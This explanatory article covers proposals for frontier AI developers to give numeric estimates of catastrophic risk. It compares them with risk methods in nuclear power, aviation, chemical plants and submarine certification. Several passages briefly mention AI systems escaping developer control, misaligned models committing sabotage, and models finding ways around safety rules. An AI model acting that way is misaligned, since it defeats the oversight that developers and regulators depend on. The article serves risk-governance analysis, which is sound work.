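# Proposals to require numeric estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI developers

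## What is a numeric risk estimate, and what do AI developers report now?

A numeric risk estimate for an AI system is a statement in figures of how likely the system is to contribute to a defined harm over a given period, and how large that harm would be. Since 2023, academics and think tanks have proposed that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) produce such estimates for catastrophic harms, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Most of the proposals borrow from nuclear power, aviation and the process industries, whose regulators have long used similar figures. Frontier developers already publish a good deal about the dangers of their models, but mostly as written descriptions and capability levels.

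### Defining risk

The word "risk" has several technical meanings. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines it more narrowly as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI because the guide centres on harm to people, society and infrastructure. A developer using the ISO 31000 definition could reasonably list a lost customer as a risk of its model, whereas Guide 51 covers only harm, regardless of who suffers it.

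Guide 51's wording doesn't specify what has to happen for the harm to occur. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk by three questions, beginning with that one: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? They described each scenario *i* with a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, where s is the scenario, p its likelihood and x its consequence. The risk of a system is the whole set of triplets.

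Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply this definition to AI. They split the work into scenario building, which traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They want developers to do both together. The triplet makes the reason fairly clear, since nobody can check a probability of "catastrophe" that isn't tied to a scenario, and decision-makers need probabilities to weigh one scenario against another.

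### The same risk in words, as a range and as a number

One hypothetical risk is that, in the year after an AI model's release, somebody uses the model to help black out a regional power grid for several days. The developer could report this risk in three ways.

- In words (a qualitative estimate): the attack is unlikely, and the damage would be severe.
- As a range (semi-quantitative): the probability for the year lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the damage between $1 billion and $10 billion.
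- As a number (quantitative): the probability for the year is 1 in 250, and the average damage, if the attack happens, is $2.5 billion.

A reader learns little from the words except that the developer has thought about grid attacks and considers them less probable than events it calls "likely". One reader may take "unlikely" to mean one chance in five, while another may take it to mean one in a thousand.

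A reader can conclude more from the range. If a regulator allowed at most 1 chance in 10,000 a year, the whole range would lie above the limit, so the model would fail. If the limit were 1 in 500, it would fall inside the range, and the reader could not tell whether the model passed. Governments already use a similar form to compare different kinds of danger. The UK's National Risk Register places pandemics and cyber attacks on a single matrix of likelihood and impact, and Touzet and colleagues give it as their example of a semi-quantitative method.

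A single number makes it possible to calculate expected losses and combine risks. Here the expected loss is $2.5 billion divided by 250, or $10 million a year, which the developer can compare with the cost of a better safeguard. If five companies each released a model that added the same risk independently, the total risk would be about 1 in 50. But a single number looks more certain than it probably is, and Touzet and colleagues ask modellers to report their uncertainty explicitly. Adding a range, as in "1 in 250, and probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", makes the estimate somewhat less decisive.

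### Scores, thresholds and estimates

Several other figures in AI policy are easy to mistake for risk estimates. The examples in this table are invented, except the one from EU law.

| Term | What it refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | How well a model does on a test | The model solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises |
| Compute threshold | An amount of computation in training, above which a rule applies | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU's AI Act |
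| Capability threshold | A level of ability that triggers extra safety measures | The model can carry out a whole network attack unaided |
| Risk threshold | A limit, set in advance, on acceptable estimated risk | At most 1 chance in 10,000 a year of a grid blackout |
| Risk estimate | The likelihood and severity of a defined harm over a stated period | 1 chance in 250 for the year, with $2.5 billion of damage |

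The compute threshold is the crudest of these because a developer can work out where its model will fall before training begins, when no one yet knows what the model can do. A developer can check a capability score against a capability threshold, and a risk estimate against a risk threshold. Turning a capability score into a risk estimate takes further information, as the grid example shows.

Suppose 20 groups a year try to attack the grid, and the developer's safeguards let half of them get useful help from the model. Suppose this help raises a group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The added probability is then about 10 × 4/10,000, which is the 1 in 250 above. This is a marginal risk, which people in the field also call uplift, because the calculation subtracts the groups' chance of success without the model.

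The hacking score bears on only one term in that calculation, the 5 in 10,000. If the developer tightens its safeguards so that only one group gets help instead of ten, the risk falls to 1 in 2,500 while the score stays at 70%. If the number of attackers doubles, the risk doubles and the score is again unchanged. This is what Touzet and colleagues mean when they call capability scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". They add that analyses based on capability alone often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm would come about. Even this one input is hard to estimate from a test, because benchmark performance probably reflects several abilities at once.

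### Capability levels in the developers' policies

Developers' safety policies start from capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the policies of the industry body's six members at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes two tests. A developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without further safeguards. If so, the developer asks whether the model is acceptable to release or train further with safeguards added.

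OpenAI names its capability levels "High" and "Critical". Its second test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk". According to the Forum, Meta used "Moderate", "High" and "Critical" to rate how far a model could enable a catastrophe, given how Meta plans to release it. Comparing the two companies' "High" ratings therefore means comparing a capability with a judgement about risk.

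Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written more than most about how it gets from ability to risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds of capability or use:

- AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- systems that can stand in for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop new ones;
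- systems with enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a later global catastrophe;
- systems that automate or dramatically speed up research and development in sensitive fields, for now meaning AI research itself.

The last of these contains numbers. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, so that further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic explains that if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, from more computing power and better algorithms together, a year at double the rate would bring about an 81-fold gain. These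 definitions are careful, but they measure cost and the pace of progress, not the probability of a catastrophe.

The policy is vaguer about the risk itself. For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the people it is worried about will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about marginal risk, but it includes no figure. Anthropic also describes severity without numbers, using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. By contrast, the UK's National Risk Register sets the threshold for a catastrophic event at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic concedes that parties may disagree greatly about what makes a good risk assessment.

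Developers also use different baselines to judge whether harm has become "more likely". For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares the present with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the Frontier Model Forum's survey, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a new model with the tools already available. The Forum warns that comparing with existing tools can produce "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cross any threshold but the additions accumulate. If five companies each reported an added risk of 1 in 250, a regulator could add these up to 1 in 50, but it could not add up five assurances of "no significant increase".

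### Verbal ratings in 2026

Anthropic issues two kinds of document under this policy. A system card accompanies a new model and mostly covers test results. A Risk Report, published every few months since February 2026, combines capabilities, routes to harm and safeguards in an overall assessment. Anthropic therefore estimates risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense of the word, but it states the result in adjectives rather than numbers.

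Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, uses both levels and adjectives. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, its label for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2", its label for help with new ones. It finds no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) as "low".

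In February, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again used "very low", this time for the existing model Claude Fable 5. In August, the company raised its general rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

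These ratings cover different models, but they show the direction in which risk changed, though not by how much. The risk rose in April but was still rated "very low", so that label must cover a range of probabilities, and Anthropic's headline ratings don't give a number for either end of the range. The higher rating in August could reflect a slight increase or a tenfold one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment by type. It treats the risk from each type as the product of three factors: how likely that misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to get past the company's countermeasures. This has the structure of a quantitative estimate, but the report fills it in with words instead of numbers. For example, it calls severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed "very unlikely", and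 catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Probabilities expressed in words are hard to multiply. One reader might take those two phrases as 1% and 60%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of misalignment that causes harm nobody stops. Another might take them as 5% and 55%, which leaves about 2.3%, more than five times as much. Both readings seem consistent with the wording.

Outside reviewers can still dispute a verbal rating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research twice. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*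 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two positions are compatible because the threshold concerns ability and the rating concerns harm. However, METR and Anthropic cannot tell from the word "low" whether they have roughly the same probability in mind.

Developers describe risk in words partly because they have no record of AI-caused catastrophes to work from, whereas nuclear engineers can often start from records of how frequently a component has failed. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates for frontier AI are therefore more qualitative, and that any numbers often come from consulting experts. This is a fair description of the evidence, and a precise figure without data behind it would not improve it. But the same uncertainty exists when a developer writes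 "low", and a range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would show readers how wide it is.

### Who wants numbers

The proposals to go further come largely from outside the companies. The affiliations in Ziosi and colleagues' paper, for example, include university centres such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, think tanks such as The Future Society, and non-profit institutes such as SaferAI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

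The proposals vary widely in how binding they are. Some are methods that a developer may adopt or ignore. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, outline something close to a licensing system, in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and the regulator compares the results with a preset limit before certifying a system for release. They present this as one option among several and leave policymakers to set the limit.

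## What numbers do nuclear, aviation and process-industry regulators require?

Regulators in several industries already compare estimated risks with preset limits, as Touzet and colleagues suggest for AI. The limits range from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for somebody living near a British nuclear site to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But nuclear and aviation regulators also require reactors and airliners to pass fixed tests that don't take the likelihood of the accident into account. The US Navy certifies the watertightness of its submarines without using probabilities.

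### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers estimate the probability of a rare accident, such as a reactor meltdown, by breaking the accident down into more common failures, such as a pump that doesn't start.

A fault tree begins with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a plant's emergency cooling system has two pumps that share a power supply. The system fails if both pumps fail, or if the power supply fails. If each pump fails 1 time in 20, independently of the other, both will fail 1 time in 400. If the power supply fails 3 times in 400, the whole system fails about 4 times in 400, or 1 time in 100. Engineers call the "both" an AND gate and multiply the probabilities. They call the "or" an OR gate and add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

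An event tree runs in the other direction, from an initial fault forwards through the safeguards. Suppose a fault interrupts the plant's normal cooling once in 100 years. The first safeguard is the emergency system, which fails 1 time in 100. The second is a reserve water supply, which fails 1 time in 10. The tree then has three branches:

| First safeguard | Second safeguard | Outcome | Frequency |
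|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No damage | 990 in 100,000 a year |
| Fails | Works | No damage | 9 in 100,000 a year |
| Fails | Fails | Accident | 1 in 100,000 a year |

The last figure, 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, assumes that the reserve supply is no more likely to fail when the emergency system has already failed. If it is more likely to fail then, accidents are more frequent, even if each safeguard is just as reliable on its own. If the reserve supply always fails when the emergency system does, perhaps because one flood disables both, it offers no protection and the accident frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times higher. If the reserve supply merely needs the same electricity as the pumps, it will fail in the three-quarters of cases where a power failure stopped the emergency system, and the accident frequency is about 1 in 13,000 a year.

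Any such calculation therefore relies heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, explains that nuclear analysts treat the initial disturbance, the failure of the protection system and the failure of the physical barriers as statistically independent because different physical principles govern them. This assumption leads to very low accident probabilities. She also points out that duplicating a part doesn't protect against a design error, and that duplicating software is no use because both copies contain the same bug.

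### Nuclear power

In 1975, a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400, for the US government. Touzet and colleagues credit it as the first study to apply fault trees and event trees systematically to reactor accidents. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, later appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, the group endorsed the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC accepted the group's findings in January 1979 and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

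Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues date the wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from the accident. They say that traditional deterministic analysis had struggled to predict this sequence and that the new methods were well suited to it. Rasmussen's team had already identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks, though the accident didn't show that the figure of 1 in 20,000 was correct.

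Its use in ranking risks is still one of the better arguments for PRA. GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes analysts using the method to predict which risks are greatest and to find ways of reducing them. A ranking can be right even when the absolute figures are wrong. If every probability in a study is five times too low, the order of the risks is unchanged, but a plant that seems to meet a numeric limit may exceed it.

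A modern nuclear PRA has up to three levels:

- Level 1 gives the frequency of damage to the reactor core.
- Level 2 gives the probability that the containment building fails and releases radioactive material.
- Level 3 gives the consequences for public health and the environment, which depend on such things as the weather and how many people live nearby.

Analysts take the failure rates from operating records, component tests and expert judgement, and a full study may cover thousands of accident sequences.

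The UK's nuclear limits apply to the risk to people. The regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Between those levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

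Suppose the accident in the event tree above would kill a particular neighbour 1 time in 10. If the safeguards fail independently, her risk of dying in such an accident is 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the upper limit of "broadly acceptable". If they always fail together, her risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the operator has to justify not doing more to reduce it.

In a 1986 policy statement, the US NRC set two safety goals: reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. If the existing risk of accidental death is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the first goal limits the added risk to about 5 in 10 million a year. Testing a plant against these goals requires laborious Level 3 calculations, so NRC staff mostly use a simpler substitute, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per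 year.

These are goals, not licence conditions. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators use such figures to work out which safety measures are adequate, whereas other industries usually compare each risk estimate directly with the threshold.

The NRC has not required every US plant owner to submit a PRA. In 2007, it began requiring companies to describe their PRA and its results when they apply to certify a new reactor design or for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. A combined-licence holder must also complete a PRA covering Levels 1 and 2 before first loading fuel, and then keep it up to date. The full study stays with the company, where NRC staff can inspect it.

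Nearly all operating US reactors were licensed under older rules that did not require a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In 1988, the NRC asked the owners of these plants to look for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and most chose to do so with a PRA. Many have since voluntarily used their PRAs to argue for changes to their obligations, such as less frequent equipment tests, and the prospect of such relief has often been their incentive to calculate risk.

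Alongside PRA, nuclear regulators require deterministic safety analysis. The operator must show that the plant would withstand each of a fixed list of severe but credible accidents, known as design basis accidents, under pessimistic assumptions. For example, it must assume that the cooling system suddenly breaks open and that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The emergency cooling must still prevent the fuel from overheating. A 1974 US rule limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). If the calculated temperature is higher, the plant does not comply, even if the accident's probability in a PRA is negligible.

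Both methods depend on people being willing to consider the accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The researchers found that officials and companies complied with formal procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

### Aviation

Under US regulations, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely must be "extremely improbable". Guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1988 defines this as a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour, as Koessler and colleagues report.

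The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, presents the limit of one in a billion per flight hour as a consequence of a broader goal, that no catastrophic failure should happen in the lifetime of all the aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours. A failure whose probability is exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening during the fleet's lifetime.

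The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, however, and an airliner has many of them. Guidance from EASA, the European regulator, explains where the figure came from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore wanted a new design to have fewer than one such accident per 10 million flight hours from all its systems together. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

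Nobody can test a component to this standard, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation. For mechanical and electrical parts, manufacturers can combine measured failure rates in fault trees. They need another method for software, because programming errors aren't caused by parts wearing out at a known rate. According to Rushby, regulators and manufacturers demand a great deal of software assurance, meaning evidence about how carefully engineers specified, wrote and checked the program. Kierans and colleagues give the example of DO-178C, a standard that requires developers to document and trace their work throughout the software's life. This evidence may well justify confidence in the software, but it doesn't measure a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

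Certification also includes requirements that apply however unlikely a failure is. A manufacturer must show that an aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off, even if the engine has an excellent reliability record. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable.

The manufacturer submits its analysis to the regulator and cannot sell the aircraft until the regulator approves the design. This process is called type certification, and *Certified Safe* (2024) uses it as the model for a system of approving AI. The rules for running an airline use cruder numbers. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air travel, made safety management systems an international standard in 2013. Its manual offers airlines a semi-quantitative matrix for rating risks by probability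 and severity.

Aviation has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much numeric limits contributed. Leveson gives much of the credit to cautious design changes, the reporting of near misses, and the regulation and auditing of almost every part of an airline's operations. Touzet and colleagues claim only that risk modelling partly explains the safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

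### Chemical plants and other process industries

The process industries include chemical works, refineries and other plants that handle dangerous materials in bulk. Their engineers usually begin with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method that dates from the mid-1960s. A team goes through the plant item by item and asks what would happen if conditions departed from normal, such as no flow in a pipe, too much pressure in a vessel, or flow in the wrong direction. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. A HAZOP by itself lists problems but does not estimate their probabilities.

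To get numbers, engineers often take the worst scenarios from the HAZOP and do a layers of protection analysis, which resembles one branch of an event tree. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in 10 years, operators fail to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The vessel will then explode about once in 10,000 years. If the company will tolerate only one such explosion in 2 million years, it needs another safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown system that fails no more than 1 time in 200. As before, the arithmetic works only if the layers fail independently.

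IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Probability of dangerous failure per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
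|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The shutdown system in the example, at 1 in 200, would have to meet SIL 2. A SIL is a requirement for one safeguard and doesn't measure the risk of the whole plant. IEC 61508 doesn't set a tolerable level of risk either, so a company or regulator has to decide that first. For software, much as in aviation, the standard recommends development and checking techniques for each level, and these become stricter as the level rises.

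Leveson observes that most of the legislation that followed major chemical accidents requires a qualitative hazard analysis. In the European Union, the Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to send a safety report to a national authority. The report must describe the possible major accidents and "their probability or the conditions under which they occur", so an operator can comply without estimating the probability of every accident.

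US workplace safety rules require employers to carry out a hazard analysis and keep it on file. Many employers must also send the Environmental Protection Agency a risk management plan, which includes a worst-case chemical release but not its likelihood. Some sectors have numeric limits, though. Koessler and colleagues mention US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter risk thresholds near places like schools, hospitals and prisons.

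In 1984, a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Leveson takes the disaster as evidence that hazard analysis is not enough without good management, and that management may matter more than the analysis. An engineer can estimate from test records that a relief valve has a failure rate of 1 in 100, but that figure no longer applies if managers stop paying for maintenance.

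### Submarines without probabilities

In April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy believes that at least one brazed pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Sullivan told a committee of the US Congress that the submarine had about 3,000 such joints (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). At its last maintenance, the shipyard had inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine would have been substandard.

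The Navy created its SUBSAFE programme within two months. The programme aims only to ensure that a submarine stays watertight and can recover from flooding. Its officials certify a submarine on what they call objective quality evidence, such as signed records of each weld, material and pressure test. Sullivan said that without this evidence there is no basis for certification, however well somebody did the work. The office that audits the work and the office that sets the technical requirements are both independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

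SUBSAFE engineers use fault trees and event trees to trace how a catastrophe might happen. A nuclear analyst would then assign probabilities to the scenarios, but SUBSAFE engineers show by measurement and testing that the submarine can withstand each one. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Navy doesn't use probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. When NASA (2002) compared its human spaceflight programme with the Navy's submarine programme, it listed "deterministic versus probabilistic" design as one of the differences.

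The Navy does use some numbers. The figure of 14% defective joints came from inspecting real joints, and a second inspector could have checked it. Nobody could check a claim that a hull will flood once in a million years in the same way. The Navy also makes exceptions for new technology. Touzet and colleagues cite a study that used probabilistic methods to assess fires in lithium-ion batteries, for which no record of evidence yet existed, to improve the design.

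The programme's safety record is impressive. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Leveson reported in 2020 that no submarine in the programme had been lost. The Navy tightened design, maintenance, training and auditing at the same time, so this record doesn't prove that avoiding probabilities made submarines safer. Reviews in the mid-1980s also found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat firm requirements as goals.

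Leveson's objection to probabilities is not limited to submarines. She argues that most of the factors in accidents cannot be quantified, and that the ones that are quantified tend to get too much weight in decisions. She adds that researchers have run surprisingly few experiments on the accuracy of PRA, with discouraging results. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the method, but mainly if they treat a PRA result as an exact measure of safety. A plant owner who learns from a fault tree that two pumps share a power supply can act on that without believing the final probability.

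### What AI developers lack

Three conditions make the industrial calculations possible, and AI developers have none of them in full.

Frontier AI developers may find it harder than the nuclear industry to accumulate useful failure data. Leveson notes that the nuclear industry long kept to a few designs so that it could build up experience with them. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times a year, and a failure rate measured on the old model may not hold for the new one. Even though the nuclear industry had operating records, the Lewis group thought that experts there had understated their uncertainty.

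AI developers also have no fixed list of possible failures. The main hazards of a chemical plant are fire, explosion and toxic release, and Leveson writes that they have hardly changed in decades. A general-purpose AI model can perform a very wide range of tasks, and its developer may discover new abilities only after training. Touzet and colleagues argue that this makes it extremely difficult to write a complete and stable list of design basis accidents for AI. Unlike a coolant pipe, a model may also find ways around a safety rule.

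The remaining condition is that engineers can test components separately. A pump manufacturer can run a pump on a test bench, and the result still applies once the pump is in a reactor. The internal parts of an AI model emerge from training rather than design, and researchers understand them poorly. Some of the safeguards around a model are easier to test separately. For example, a developer can measure how often a filter blocks a set of dangerous requests. But people who want to misuse the model will look for requests that get through, so the measured rate may not last.

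Cybersecurity specialists already face several of these difficulties. Companies rarely publish details of breaches, attackers adapt to new defences, and one attack can spread across many connected systems. Some specialists score the severity of a software flaw and largely leave aside how likely anyone is to exploit it. Others, encouraged by insurers, estimate annual losses in dollars with a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk. Touzet and colleagues warn that users of this method often assume that the factors are independent and that extreme losses are rare, and both assumptions can make the worst outcomes look less likely than they are. Specialists can therefore produce numbers under these conditions, but those numbers are less trustworthy than a pump's failure rate.

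The Navy's approach of doing without probabilities would be hard for AI developers to copy, because SUBSAFE depends even more heavily on separate, testable parts than a PRA does. The Navy doesn't need a probability of flooding because it can inspect the joints and test the hull under pressure. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a model will escape their control. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine probabilistic and deterministic rules, as other industries do, but they accept that the deterministic part is not yet available for current models.

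## Should a risk estimate decide a release or only inform it?

AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear engineers rely on, so their estimates of catastrophic risk will be rough. Koessler and colleagues, who wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), think these estimates should inform a company's decision to release a model but not settle it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, thinks companies should adopt rough safety commitments first and revise them as they learn. Both would base the decision mainly on capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues also want somebody to state how much risk is acceptable.

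### Expert opinion in 2023

In April and May 2023, GovAI researchers asked 92 specialists what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from AI companies. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report that 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a powerful model, including 92% who agreed strongly, and that 94% agreed they should do so before training one.

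Few surveys of experts find this much agreement, but it is weak evidence of support for numeric estimates. Respondents were agreeing that companies should take "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks", which a purely verbal assessment would satisfy. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement. When they named specific frameworks for managing risk across a whole company, such as ISO 31000, support fell to 57% and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". They also chose respondents with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they suggest that later surveys include safety engineers from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

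In a result that comes closer to a risk threshold, 86% of respondents agreed that companies should publish their views on the risks of AGI, including the level of risk they are willing to take. When invited to suggest other practices, one respondent wanted companies to predict publicly how often harmful AI incidents would happen, and another wanted an annual report comparing the predicted effects of a company's work with the actual ones.

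In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (July 2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten. They left out plain fault trees and event trees, which reduce a catastrophe to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events, because Koessler and Schuett expected AI risk to involve politics and competition as well as failing parts. They generally preferred qualitative techniques, since nobody has data on the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe. But they wrote that quantification "should at least be attempted", because it makes concerns more concrete and easier to compare.

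They strongly recommended the Delphi technique for estimating likelihoods. A company sends questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and give their reasons. The company then circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise their own. This usually continues for two to four rounds. For known quantities and near-term forecasts, the technique is usually more accurate than averaging individual guesses or holding an open discussion.

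There is little evidence that longer-term forecasts are accurate. Koessler and Schuett found one study, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in the US mental health profession would happen over 30 years. A forecaster could do that well without being able to tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 risk.

Koessler and Schuett also warned that companies may find it easier to use these techniques than to act on the results. They left open how much risk a company should accept.

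### Two uses for a limit

Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung took up that question in June 2024. They offer a template for a risk threshold, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They use percentage points because relative increases mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

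In the power-grid example, the model helps ten groups a year and adds about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly probability of a blackout. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percentage points.

The developer could compare its estimate with the limit directly, as companies in other industries usually do. The model fails at 0.4 points, so the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. If only two groups can now get help, the added risk is 0.08 points and the release can go ahead.

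Alternatively, the developer could use the limit to choose a capability threshold. If ten groups get help, each can add no more than 0.01 percentage points, so a group's chance of success can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2 in 10,000. The capability threshold is then the level of hacking ability that doubles an attacker's chance of success. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. The developer can test each new model's hacking ability instead of estimating the whole risk again.

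Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies:

1. define risk thresholds, so that their decisions rest on a stated principle;
2. use these to help set capability thresholds;
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide.

A company may also compare its estimates directly with the limit, but the figure should not decide the outcome by itself in either use. An estimate above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests. SaferAI gives its risk thresholds a stronger role.

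The advice leaves companies a lot of discretion. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too high, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Any estimate of AI risk is open to doubt at present, so a company could usually find a reason to distrust one it disliked. Notifying a regulator would constrain the company more, especially if the regulator could veto the release, an option Koessler and colleagues mention.

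### Arguments for and against

A risk threshold is attractive mainly because it concerns the harm itself. A model can cross a capability threshold and still be harmless, perhaps because nobody who wants to misuse it can get access. A risk threshold also lets a company compare dangers such as cyber attacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Otherwise, it might unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates would solve this problem even without a threshold.

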